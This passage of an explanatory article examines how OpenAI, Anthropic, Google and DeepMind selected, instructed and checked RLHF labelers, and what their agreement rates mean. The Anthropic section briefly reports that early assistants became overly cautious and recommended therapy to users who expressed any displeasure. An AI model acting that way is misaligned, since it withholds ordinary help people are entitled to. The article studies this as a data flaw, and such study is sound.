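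The evidence for that match is limited. OpenAI's published survey results cover age and education but not politics, religion or income. Old people's views were poorly represented in every model tested, including models that had never been trained on labelers' judgments, so a lack of old labelers can't be the whole reason. The figures also fit poorly with the simple explanation that liberal labelers made the model liberal. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a version of GPT-3 that had only been pretrained on internet text scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. A later model trained with human feedback scored 0.721 and 0.661, so it matched both groups less well, with a larger drop for very conservative people. Part of the explanation is that this model usually put nearly all its probability on a single answer, while real groups are divided. The researchers say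 they can't trace the result to particular labelers, because OpenAI has not published the data behind the models it sells.

Experiments that control who does the rating give firmer evidence. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently. InstructGPT's five-group experiment could easily have missed such an effect. If each group contained a similar mix of people, the group left out would resemble the other four. A model could then do well on that group by learning a preference common to all 40 labelers, even if the preference was rare elsewhere.

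Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers clearly do not represent everyone who will use or be affected by the models, and they do not claim that these were the right people to ask. They aimed to show that the method can fit a model to a specific group for a specific purpose. They add that customers also influenced the model, because the training prompts came largely from people whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. No choice of labelers could satisfy everyone, because people want incompatible things from a model.

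Coyne goes further and calls the objection misplaced if labelers are only meant to reproduce the designers' judgments. In that case, a laboratory should choose people who think like its researchers, and a representative sample would do the job worse. This is a fair defense of the ranking test, but the objection then applies to the researchers, who are an even smaller and less representative group. The defense also assumes that labelers set their own views aside. When the instructions leave a case open and nobody asks the researchers about it, a labeler has little to rely on except those views.

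One remedy is to have several people judge the same outputs, which at least reveals where they disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which at least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. Using ten labelers per prompt is expensive, because the same amount of labor covers only a tenth as many prompts. Ouyang and colleagues gave cost as their reason for having a single labeler judge most comparisons. Another remedy is to consult the public about the rules instead of changing who does the labeling. OpenAI reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules where respondents disagreed with them.

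## Instructions, training and daily supervision

Labelers passed the 2020 summarization trial by agreeing with OpenAI's researchers often enough on a small set of posts. They then judged many posts that no researcher had labeled, while the models' summaries changed from batch to batch. The researchers tried to keep these later judgments close to their own through written instructions, regular checks and frequent conversation. Stiennon and colleagues describe this system in the most detail, and later OpenAI projects borrowed much of it.

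### Instructions written from disagreements

The summarization instructions grew out of the researchers' early disagreements with their first few labelers. By the time the researchers wrote the instructions, they knew which trade-offs caused trouble. Two researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed on it about 95% of the time, well above their usual rate, although discussion can also lead people to share a mistake.

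For labelers comparing summaries of Reddit posts, researchers listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. A summary should capture the essence of the post, read clearly, be accurate, serve the same purpose as the post, be concise and match the post's style. The researchers also supplied an example comparison and a table explaining Reddit slang. They gave no rule for weighing one quality against another, and told labelers they would learn this through practice and feedback.

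One comparison of two summaries, which the researchers picked for its difficulty, shows why a rule would have been hard to write. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is about to shop for wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law, and is afraid she will cry. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. This is inaccurate, because she never expresses doubt about trying on dresses. The other summary is accurate but leaves out most of the story, saying only that she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers had ranked essence above accuracy, which favors the first summary, yet only four of the seven labelers chose it.

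For a separate task, scoring summaries from 1 to 7, the researchers also had a few labelers try the written instructions first, then added answers to common questions at the end. The accuracy scale in particular needed explaining. A summary with no errors earned a 7, but one that made any statement not in the post, however small, could score no higher than 5. The researchers referred labelers who were confused about the 6 to the list of answers.

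### Reading the summary before the post

After the paid trial, which gave immediate feedback, labelers moved on to large batches with no answers attached. For each pair, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations". Someone who already knows the post can fill gaps in a summary without noticing them. In the wedding example, a labeler who has read the post knows why the woman might cry, but one who sees only the second summary can't tell that the subject is a shopping trip or that she misses her mother.

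The notes could also help labelers catch errors. In another post, a vet's assistant complains that only one flea treatment, Comfortis, still works. One summary says that fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis. A labeler who wrote down that Comfortis had stopped working would then read in the post that it still worked. Researchers suspected in 2019 that labelers were taking a shortcut by choosing whichever summary copied the source. This procedure probably also made that shortcut harder, because labelers had to work out what each summary meant before they could look for copied sentences.

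After reading the post, the labeler compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred. They used the strength of the preference to estimate, for each labeler, how confident a choice had to be before it would match the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. That threshold might be just off the middle of the scale for a cautious labeler, but at the ends for someone who gave strong scores freely.

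### Checks during routine work

Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, so the researchers needed some overlap to see whether labelers were applying the same standards. About 10 to 20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool. If 20 labelers each judge 100 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are the same for everyone, they make 2,000 judgments but cover only 1,715 different pairs. The overlap reduced coverage, but it let the researchers see who often disagreed with the rest, and they could show labelers the disputed cases.

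Comparing labelers with one another could not reveal a mistake that everyone made, so the researchers occasionally labeled some of the same items themselves and compared their choices with each labeler's. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues first completed about 100 comparisons themselves, then gave the same comparisons to every labeler.

Labelers' standards can also drift over months, as new people join and experienced labelers change their minds about what matters. If everyone drifts together, labelers will still agree with each other. To catch this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons in most batches between a summary from an early model, trained only to imitate, and the Reddit poster's own. How often labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant, within the noise.

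This check can catch large changes but not small ones. If each batch contained, say, 400 such pairs and labelers chose the model's summary 40% of the time, chance alone could easily move the result by five points between two batches. The figure could also stay the same even if labelers changed how they judged the newer models' summaries.

### Why removing weaker labels did not help

The researchers tried leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least, which did not help. They also tried leaving out low-confidence labels, but this made the reward model worse, even though it learned less from those labels than from high-confidence ones.

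Stiennon and colleagues did not test the cause, but another of their results suggests one. Doubling the number of training comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. Filtering out half the labels would therefore reduce accuracy by about that much, unless the remaining labels were clean enough to compensate. The weaker labels were also still useful, since random mistakes usually weaken what a reward model learns without reversing it.

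Low-confidence labels may also have helped the reward model learn when two summaries are about equally good, which confident labels could not do. When labelers are unsure and split evenly between two summaries, the model learns to give both about the same score. Without such cases, it trains mostly on pairs where one summary is clearly better, but then has to score many similar outputs from a single model.

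The researchers kept only high-confidence labels in the set they used to choose between reward models. Labels in this set are not used for training, so doubtful ones only make it harder to tell which reward model is best.

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on WebGPT and InstructGPT, said on the podcast TalkRL that a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one. He said he worried more about biases people share, such as a preference for longer answers. Removing the labelers who disagree most with their colleagues would not fix such a bias, and might remove the few who don't have it. Schulman's remedy was to tell labelers to reward brevity.

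### Second readers on the book project

OpenAI's next summarization project tried a different instruction about length. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize short passages of a novel, then combine those summaries into summaries of longer sections until it had covered the whole book. Labelers wrote and compared summaries at each stage.

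In the 2020 project, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically afterwards. For book summaries, Wu and colleagues asked labelers to judge how well each summary used its own length. Given one summary of 100 tokens and another of 200, labelers were to pick the one that made better use of its tokens. Length then had no significant effect on the quality results, but the researchers had also changed the task and set limits on length, so the instruction may not be the only reason.

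The researchers on the book summarization project rehired many of the 2020 labelers, who already knew the routine. They also added peer review, in which a second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a finished task and the first labeler could respond. Labelers who combined summaries written by other people could also comment on those summaries.

This kind of review can show why two labelers disagree, while the shared pool shows only that they do. The second labeler might point out that a summary gives an action to the wrong character, and the first might reply with the sentence that supports it. Labelers also give each other feedback that researchers would otherwise have to give. However, two labelers who misunderstand the instructions in the same way will approve each other's work. Wu and colleagues give no figures on how much the reviews improved the labels.

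To save labelers' time, Wu and colleagues had them work through consecutive passages of a book in one sitting, so that they would not have to catch up on the story each time. As a result, the labelers had more of the story to draw on than the model did when it summarized the same passage. The researchers list this arrangement among their mistakes, because the labelers and the model were no longer doing quite the same task and the software became more complicated.

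### The website and the chat room

For the 2020 project, the researchers built their own labeling website instead of using a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each labeler had a profile, so the researchers could assign different work to different labelers. The site had separate screens for naive interpretations, comparisons and scores, and could store all the results in one database.

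Labelers could also use the site to raise a concern about a question or explain a decision, which the 2019 interface had not allowed. Their explanations helped persuade the researchers that labelers had good reasons for preferring news articles' opening sentences to human-written summaries.

Labelers asked questions and discussed difficult comparisons with each other in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasionally made one-on-one video calls to go over disagreements. Ouyang and colleagues also used a chat room for InstructGPT, where they answered questions about cases the instructions did not cover. The book researchers used the messaging service Slack and also invited criticism of their own work.

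A chat room lets labelers share a good answer quickly, but it makes their judgments less independent. If five people settle a hard case together and then judge similar cases the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who worked separately.

The projects on Reddit summarization, web question answering and book summarization all paid labelers by the hour. This meant labelers didn't lose money by taking the time to write a careful interpretation or ask a question, as they would have if paid per comparison.

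### How the InstructGPT instructions changed

Ouyang and colleagues revised the InstructGPT labeling instructions throughout the project, as labelers found confusing passages and the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. They told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations.

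Suppose a customer asks for a cruel joke about a religious group. One output is a polished version of that joke, and the other is a gentle joke that avoids the insult. A labeler should generally prefer the cruel joke under the training priorities and the gentle one under the evaluation priorities.

Ouyang and colleagues say that the evaluation priorities reflected what they really cared about. They did not use those priorities in training because doing so would have required deciding when a model should refuse a request. Acceptable risk varies from one application to another, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. They report that the resulting model, InstructGPT, usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm, and that it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when they told both models to be as biased as possible.

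Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, labelers could favor a slightly less truthful or slightly more harmful output if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Early in the project, labelers also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. An insulting paragraph could do harm in a public chatbot but help someone train a program to detect insults. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer from the text alone,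 though they can miss harms that depend on who is reading. Because the form changed repeatedly, older prompts lacked answers to newer questions.

An instruction could also have unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and went on to discuss the cannonball's size, weight and density. The researchers suspect that labelers rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to favor it. They didn't test this by training another model under different instructions.

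WebGPT's instructions grew long as well. Labelers got a video and a detailed document, and comparing two answers in full took seven steps, including checking every claim against its sources. The researchers required the full procedure only 10% of the time. Toward the end of the project, they removed an option to flag bad questions because they thought labelers were overusing it, and they made two of the optional ratings compulsory. Yet they trained the reward model only on the final verdict, since they could not get much improvement from labelers' other responses. Schulman called this frustrating and said that the instruction manuals were becoming "pretty unwieldy". The extra steps may still have made labelers' verdicts more careful, but the researchers did not measure this.

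### The labelers' opinions of the work

Along with the survey of InstructGPT labelers' backgrounds, Ouyang and colleagues asked what they thought of the job. Nineteen people answered. The published percentages convert to these numbers of people:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions were clear | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
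| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No respondent to OpenAI's labeler survey strongly disagreed with any statement, and labelers wrote that they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were. But about half of the roughly 40 labelers did not answer, and unhappy labelers may have been less likely to reply or may already have left. The survey therefore suggests that the job suited many of those who stayed, but it is weaker evidence about everyone OpenAI hired.

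All 19 found the instructions clear, but InstructGPT's labelers still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Even with clear instructions, a labeler may have to decide whether a dull, accurate answer is better than a lively one with a small mistake.

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT's labelers the same statements and got similar results. They also asked whether labelers had found any shortcuts for working faster and, if so, what they were. In 2019, researchers had to infer a shortcut from labelers' choices. Asking directly takes little effort, but labelers might hesitate to tell an employer about a shortcut that lowers the quality of their work.

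### How researchers and labelers divided the work

Preparing and supervising the labels took time from both groups:

| Work | Researchers' time | Labelers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Compare many summaries and discuss disagreements | A few early labelers do the same |
| Instructions | Write them, answer common questions, revise them | A few people try new instructions; everyone learns the changes |
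| Initial training | Choose answers and explain them | Everyone completes a paid practice set |
| Routine comparisons | Choose which models' outputs to send | Write interpretations, compare, state confidence |
| Shared pool | Calculate agreement and select cases to discuss | Spend 10 to 20% of their items on it |
| Comparison with researchers | Label some of the same items | No extra work on items they have already judged |
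| Questions and feedback | Answer in chat, hold office hours, make calls | Ask, discuss and join calls |
| Second-labeler review, for books | Set up the process | Write feedback and respond to it |
| Website | Build and maintain it | None |

Stiennon and colleagues write that the training data took thousands of labeler hours and "significant researcher time to ensure quality", but they do not say how much time the researchers spent. Some of that time came from outside the team, since they thank a colleague, Beth Barnes, for help with hiring labelers.

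WebGPT's researchers completed a set of 100 comparisons. Labelers took about ten minutes per comparison on average. At that speed, the set would take about 17 hours of researcher time, or two working days, if only one researcher did each comparison. Each labeler who finished the set would also spend about 17 hours on it, so ten labelers would need about 170 hours in total. The researchers would not have to repeat their part for each labeler.

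Labelers' hours rise mainly with the number of comparisons, while researchers' hours depend more on how many different tasks and people they manage. A team that doubles its output can keep using the same instructions and website, but a team with twice as many people will probably have more questions and need more video calls. Changing the instructions partway through takes up both labelers' and researchers' time and leaves researchers with older labels that follow different rules.

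## How Anthropic and Google's laboratories staffed the same work

OpenAI's researchers tested candidate labelers before training models on their labels, then stayed in close contact with the people they kept. Anthropic, Google and DeepMind (a London laboratory under the same parent company as Google) collected human judgments at about the same time, and each simplified a different part of this process. Anthropic skipped the agreement test, Google relied on majority votes, and DeepMind kept a strict test but replaced much of the conversation with labelers by using short tutorials and narrow questions.

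### Anthropic chose labelers by how they wrote

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a general assistant with 52 billion parameters was trained. In a chat window, labelers asked for help with any task that could be done in text and got two replies. They picked the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a second task, labelers tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

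The researchers started on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they invited American workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. They began collecting data before deciding whom to keep. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of it, so the researchers reviewed the sophistication and variety of those people's conversations and put the workers who did well on a list of "select" workers. They vetted freelancers from Upwork with a similarly light process and ended up with about 30 select workers, about half from each site. A wider pool of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly, mostly to the provocation task.

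Candidates for OpenAI's summarization project had to pass a trial before producing training data, whereas Anthropic's labelers produced data while the researchers were still choosing among them. Anthropic therefore got data sooner, but much of the early data came from people nobody had checked.

Bai and colleagues chose labelers for their writing because they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and because writing was much easier to check. But when labelers reviewed each other's conversations, their performance as reviewers matched poorly with the researchers' opinion of those same labelers' conversations. The review scores were noisy, so this result counts against the guess but does not refute it. It does leave little evidence for it.

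The half of the select workers on Mechanical Turk supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a usual week, at least four times as many per person as the half on Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks, and because they earned money per task, they had a reason to keep conversations short. The researchers used both sites throughout, but found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

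### What "helpful" meant to Anthropic's labelers

The researchers mostly let labelers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful. They hoped a large, varied set of judgments would be worth as much as a smaller set they had checked closely.

Labelers still had a page of expanded instructions for the helpfulness task, which told them to check specific claims and never to reward a reply for saying something false. In one of its examples, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply quoting $317 is terrible because the model has no access to prices, while one that admits this and guesses at a few hundred dollars is good. Even so, labelers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

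The researchers talked to the select workers every day on Slack, where they announced tasks and discussed difficult cases. The workers also reported bugs there. When they pointed out that one type of model was slow to reply, which lowered their earnings because they were paid by the task, the researchers raised the rate.

Anthropic's researchers and labelers preferred the same reply in about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was harder than usual. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, which is possible because labelers' random mistakes partly cancel out in training.

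Gold tasks fitted this design badly. Each labeler wrote their own side of the conversation, so two labelers rarely faced the same choice, and the models kept changing. Agreement between a conversation's author and a reviewer was also a poor guide to labeler quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, the two replies became harder to tell apart, and people who often raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores. A filter based on agreement would have excluded some of the labelers the researchers most wanted.

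### A new model every week

Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm in total. It gathered the last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks, and researchers replaced the models in the chat window roughly once a week during that time. Each time, they retrained on old and new comparisons together, as OpenAI had for summarization. They kept several versions in use at once, partly because a model's replies become more alike with training, and using only one version would have made the data less varied.

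The purpose was to get labels on good replies, which early models seldom wrote. Choosing between good replies is harder, and the final reward model predicted labelers' choices 74% of the time on data from the earliest models and 67% on data from the latest.

To test whether the fresh data helped, the researchers trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from the earliest data and the other from an even mixture of early, middle and late data. Labelers clearly preferred the second. The models' improvement may not fully explain this, because Bai and colleagues think the labelers probably got better during the project too.

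The provocation task had a flaw that took longer to show. Labelers always picked the more harmful reply, so each conversation got worse as it went on, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Early assistants became overly cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. In early trials, the researchers had labelers pick the less harmful reply instead, but some found it confusing to provoke the model while rewarding good behavior, and made errors. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

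### LaMDA: ratings and majority votes

Labelers for Google's chat model LaMDA judged one reply at a time, answering yes, no or maybe to whether it was sensible, specific and interesting (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). For example, "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific because it would fit almost any conversation. Five people judged each reply, and at least three had to say yes for it to pass.

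To judge safety, three people checked each reply against a list of rules covering topics such as slurs, medical advice and conspiracy theories. A reply passed only if at least two of the three cleared it on every rule.

Voting can make up for light screening. If each labeler is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with three labelers and 90% with five. But the laboratory pays for three or five judgments to get one label, and voting doesn't correct mistakes that most of the labelers share. Yes-or-no labels also can't rank two replies that both pass every check.

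A vendor supplied the safety labelers, 116 people in the United States. They judged conversations held by 106 volunteers, some of whom Google may have counted more than once, and 20 paid workers. Before the safety labeling began, ten people tried the task on 25 conversations each, and four specialists judged another 100 to create a reference set for checking labelers' work. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did limited work comparing labelers with experts and refining the instructions, and didn't study patterns in the disagreements.

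The quality data covered 6,400 conversations, and the paper gives their total length as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller figure probably counts only the model's turns, because each conversation had to last at least 14 turns and a total of 61,000 would make the average less than 10. The safety data covered 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. In another 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns, labelers looked up the model's factual claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found.

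Google trained LaMDA to predict the labels instead of using reinforcement learning. The model could then write several replies, discard those it scored as unsafe and send the best remaining one. The predicted ratings served part of the purpose of a reward model, but they came from yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons.

### GopherCite: a hard test and a short quotation

DeepMind's GopherCite answered questions and supported its answers with word-for-word quotes from web pages. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) recruited raters for *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* through a crowdsourcing site, accepting only people in the United Kingdom who had English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree.

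The researchers then gave 100 of these people 20 comparisons that the researchers had already labeled. To pass, a candidate had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on which answer was better, excluding ties. Candidates also needed 85% agreement on whether an answer was plausible and on whether the quotation supported it. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool of "super raters" to 113, and this group supplied all the human-labeled training data.

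The required agreement rate was higher than InstructGPT's 75%, but the test was so short that someone who agreed with the researchers on 75% of comparisons in the long run would still match them on at least 17 out of 20 in about 23% of attempts. The two narrower questions made passing by luck less likely, as did a check at the start of each new experiment. Labelers judged four easy examples and then saw the right answers with explanations. Those who missed more than one had their data thrown out.

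DeepMind's labelers needed less instruction because their task was narrower. DeepMind told them to decide only from the answer and the quotation in front of them, without looking anything up. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were to prefer it. Otherwise they used their own judgment, with a few hints, such as favoring shorter evidence, and they had to give a reason of at least seven words. For demonstrations, the researchers prompted an existing model for tens of thousands of answers and had labelers pick out good ones for it to imitate, rather than write their own.

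This approach gave up checking whether answers were true. A passage from a web page can support a false statement, and GopherCite showed no improvement on a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions.

Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons, of which 27,425 came from the super raters and 5,817 were converted from an existing fact-checking dataset. They went through the cycle of collecting labels and retraining six times.

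They also tested the result on new labelers from outside the pool, who had passed only the easy check. These labelers found the first answer from the model trained by imitation both plausible and supported on 36% of a set of explanatory questions. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers from the same model, the figure was 58%. So the reward model trained on the super raters' choices picked answers that other people also rated higher, although the new labelers came from a similar population.

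### Sparrow: one rule at a time

DeepMind's next project, the chat model Sparrow, reused some of GopherCite's data and relied on a similar group of British graduates. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, dropped the 85% test. New labelers did five to ten practice tasks and saw the researchers' answer and an explanation after each. They then judged a set of clear-cut examples, and the researchers used data only from those who got at least 75% right when collecting comparisons and ratings of whether Sparrow had followed a rule.

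The larger change was that the researchers divided the question of whether a conversation is harmful into 23 short rules, each of which made sense on its own. To answer the broad question, a labeler has to think of all the ways a conversation could be harmful and decide how bad is bad enough, and two careful people can easily differ on both. One of the rules is "Do not offer financial advice", with a note that general questions about investment are fine. A labeler saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated the conversation on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

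The researchers reduced each rating to "broken" or "followed" and dropped the unsure ones. They trained a model to estimate, from a conversation and the text of a rule, the chance that Sparrow had broken the rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined its average score on the rules with the score from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons.

To test the idea, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, labelers tried to get Sparrow to break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to get it to say anything harmful. Other labelers then judged every conversation using both the general question and the specific rules. Chance-corrected agreement between labelers was 0.37 on the general question and 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether Sparrow had broken any of them.

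Models also learned more from the narrower questions. The researchers measured how often a model gave a rule-breaking conversation a higher score than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.85 for the model that was given the rules and 0.77 for one that only learned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. With half the data, the first model still reached 0.81. But the researchers had built the two models differently, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

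Rules don't cover harms that their writers didn't anticipate. At least 19 of 566 conversations meant to elicit harm in general produced a kind of harm that no rule covered. Each rule also needs its own data. The researchers limited the more upsetting topics to protect labelers, and ended up with 4,302 ratings on whether Sparrow claimed to have feelings but only 284 on sexual aggression. Overall, Sparrow broke the rule being tested in 8% of conversations, but training had not helped with stereotypes, insults or medical advice, which the researchers attributed partly to a lack of data.

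Because the work was split, many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rules, and they could unknowingly prefer a reply that broke one.

Sparrow's rule model drew on 14,576 conversations. Its reward model used 49,861 new comparisons, most of them among four replies, and 23,412 from GopherCite.

### What the designs have in common

| Project | Source of labelers | Selection | Instruction | Contact with researchers | Judgment |
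|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | Upwork and Scale AI | Agreement with researchers, test answers, self-report | Detailed and often revised | Shared chat room | Ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Anthropic's assistant | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Spot-checks of writing | Examples, but few fixed criteria | Daily on Slack | Better, or more harmful, of two replies |
| Google, LaMDA | Vendor for safety labels | Majority votes in place of strict screening | Definitions and a list of safety rules | Pilot with ten people | Yes, no or maybe for each quality |
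| DeepMind, GopherCite | Crowdsourcing site, UK graduates | 85% agreement with researchers | Short definitions, four worked examples | Written reasons for choices | Better of two answers, plus two narrow questions |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | Crowdsourcing site, UK graduates | 75% on clear-cut examples | Practice tasks with explanations | Written comments | Best of several replies; one rule at a time |

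All five projects got a useful training signal from their labelers, so a laboratory could get one without a strict agreement test or without daily conversation. Anthropic's case is the strongest evidence of this, because its labelers so seldom agreed with its researchers.

Every laboratory still set some minimum standard for labelers. When Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, it found considerably worse data in spot-checks, though the researchers did not study this systematically. The table doesn't show which design was best, because the tasks ranged from checking a quotation to open-ended conversation, the models differed in size and training, and no laboratory tried another's design on its own model. GopherCite's labelers might have agreed with the researchers less if they had been judging open-ended conversations, and Anthropic's assistant might have been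 better with stricter screening. Laboratories are also more likely to publish projects that worked, so failed designs could easily be missing from the record.

### Less disclosure since 2022

For newer models, outsiders can hardly make even this rough comparison. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. He found that developers mostly explain the form of the human judgments, but give limited detail on how they select and train labelers or how labelers' backgrounds might affect the data. He also criticizes recent work for not disclosing how human feedback was collected, which he thinks raises serious questions about hidden labor. His sample includes the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper, so some of the companies that no longer disclose this once described their labelers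 at length.

Some of the change may be in the work itself, since Chalkidis notes that developers increasingly train on text and judgments from models. Public documents can't show how much, because they would have the same gap whether a company hired fewer labelers or just stopped describing them.

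## How agreement was measured and what the figures mean

An agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same output. Agreement between labelers indicates whether they apply similar standards, and their agreement with researchers indicates whether those are the standards the laboratory wanted. Researchers also measured agreement among themselves as a benchmark, because if the people who designed the task often disagree, they can't expect labelers to match them every time.

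The published agreement rates run from 38% to 77%, but they are not directly comparable because labelers chose among four outputs in 2019 and between two in most later projects. Researchers also treated ties differently, and some measured agreement on harder material than others.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random agree 25% of the time when there are four outputs and 50% of the time when there are two. Chance-corrected agreement adjusts for this, so that random choice scores 0 in both cases:

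chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

In 2019, two researchers agreed on the happiest of four continuations 62% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance was (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.49. In 2020, labelers and researchers picked the same summary out of two 77% of the time. Random picks would agree 50% of the time, so the corrected figure was (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.54. The correction narrows the gap from 15 points to about 5.

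| Project | Pair of people | Options | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, happy continuations | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two labelers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two labelers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2020, summaries from one model | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
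| | Researcher and labeler | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2020, all training data | Researcher and labeler | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two labelers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| WebGPT | Researcher and labeler | 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| | Two labelers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two screened labelers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out labelers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researcher and labeler | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

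The corrected figures assume that every option is equally likely to be chosen. This is reasonable when all the outputs come from one model, because the output in the first position is then no more likely to be good than the one in the last. Many other studies use Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often people gave each answer. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low even when people usually agree, if one model wins most of the comparisons.

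Suppose two labelers each prefer the new model's output on 90% of comparisons, and they agree on 90% of comparisons. A correction that assumes both options are equally likely gives 0.80. But two people who chose at random, picking the new model 90% of the time, would agree on 82% of comparisons, so kappa is only 0.44. Because of this problem, *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports the uncorrected rate. For the same reason, the corrected figures in the table are not comparable with kappas from other papers.

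### What changed between 2019 and 2020

Corrected agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement among the researchers stayed about the same, at 0.48 and 0.46. The improvement probably came from the labelers, whom OpenAI's researchers had begun to select and train themselves. If the comparisons had become easier, agreement among the researchers should have risen too.

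Stiennon and colleagues measured the 77% figure only on pairs of summaries from a single model trained to imitate, because they had labeled more of those pairs than any other kind. Across all the training data, they estimated that labelers agreed with them less often, 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correction, which is still far above the 2019 level.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two points and four points respectively, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. It doesn't show that labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other.

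The correction also doesn't make choosing among four outputs fully equivalent to choosing between two. Suppose two of four summaries are obviously bad and the other two are equally good. Two careful people would each reject the bad ones and pick at random from the rest, so they would agree 50% of the time and have a corrected score of 0.33. If they saw only the two good summaries, they would still agree 50% of the time, but their corrected score would be 0. Comparing the two years can therefore support conclusions about a large change, but not about a difference of a few hundredths.

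### Conflicting figures in the 2019 paper

Ziegler and colleagues give two versions of the 2019 agreement rates. In their main text, researchers agreed with Scale AI's labelers 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. An appendix table gives those numbers as the agreement between labelers, and lists researcher-labeler agreement as 44% and 38%.

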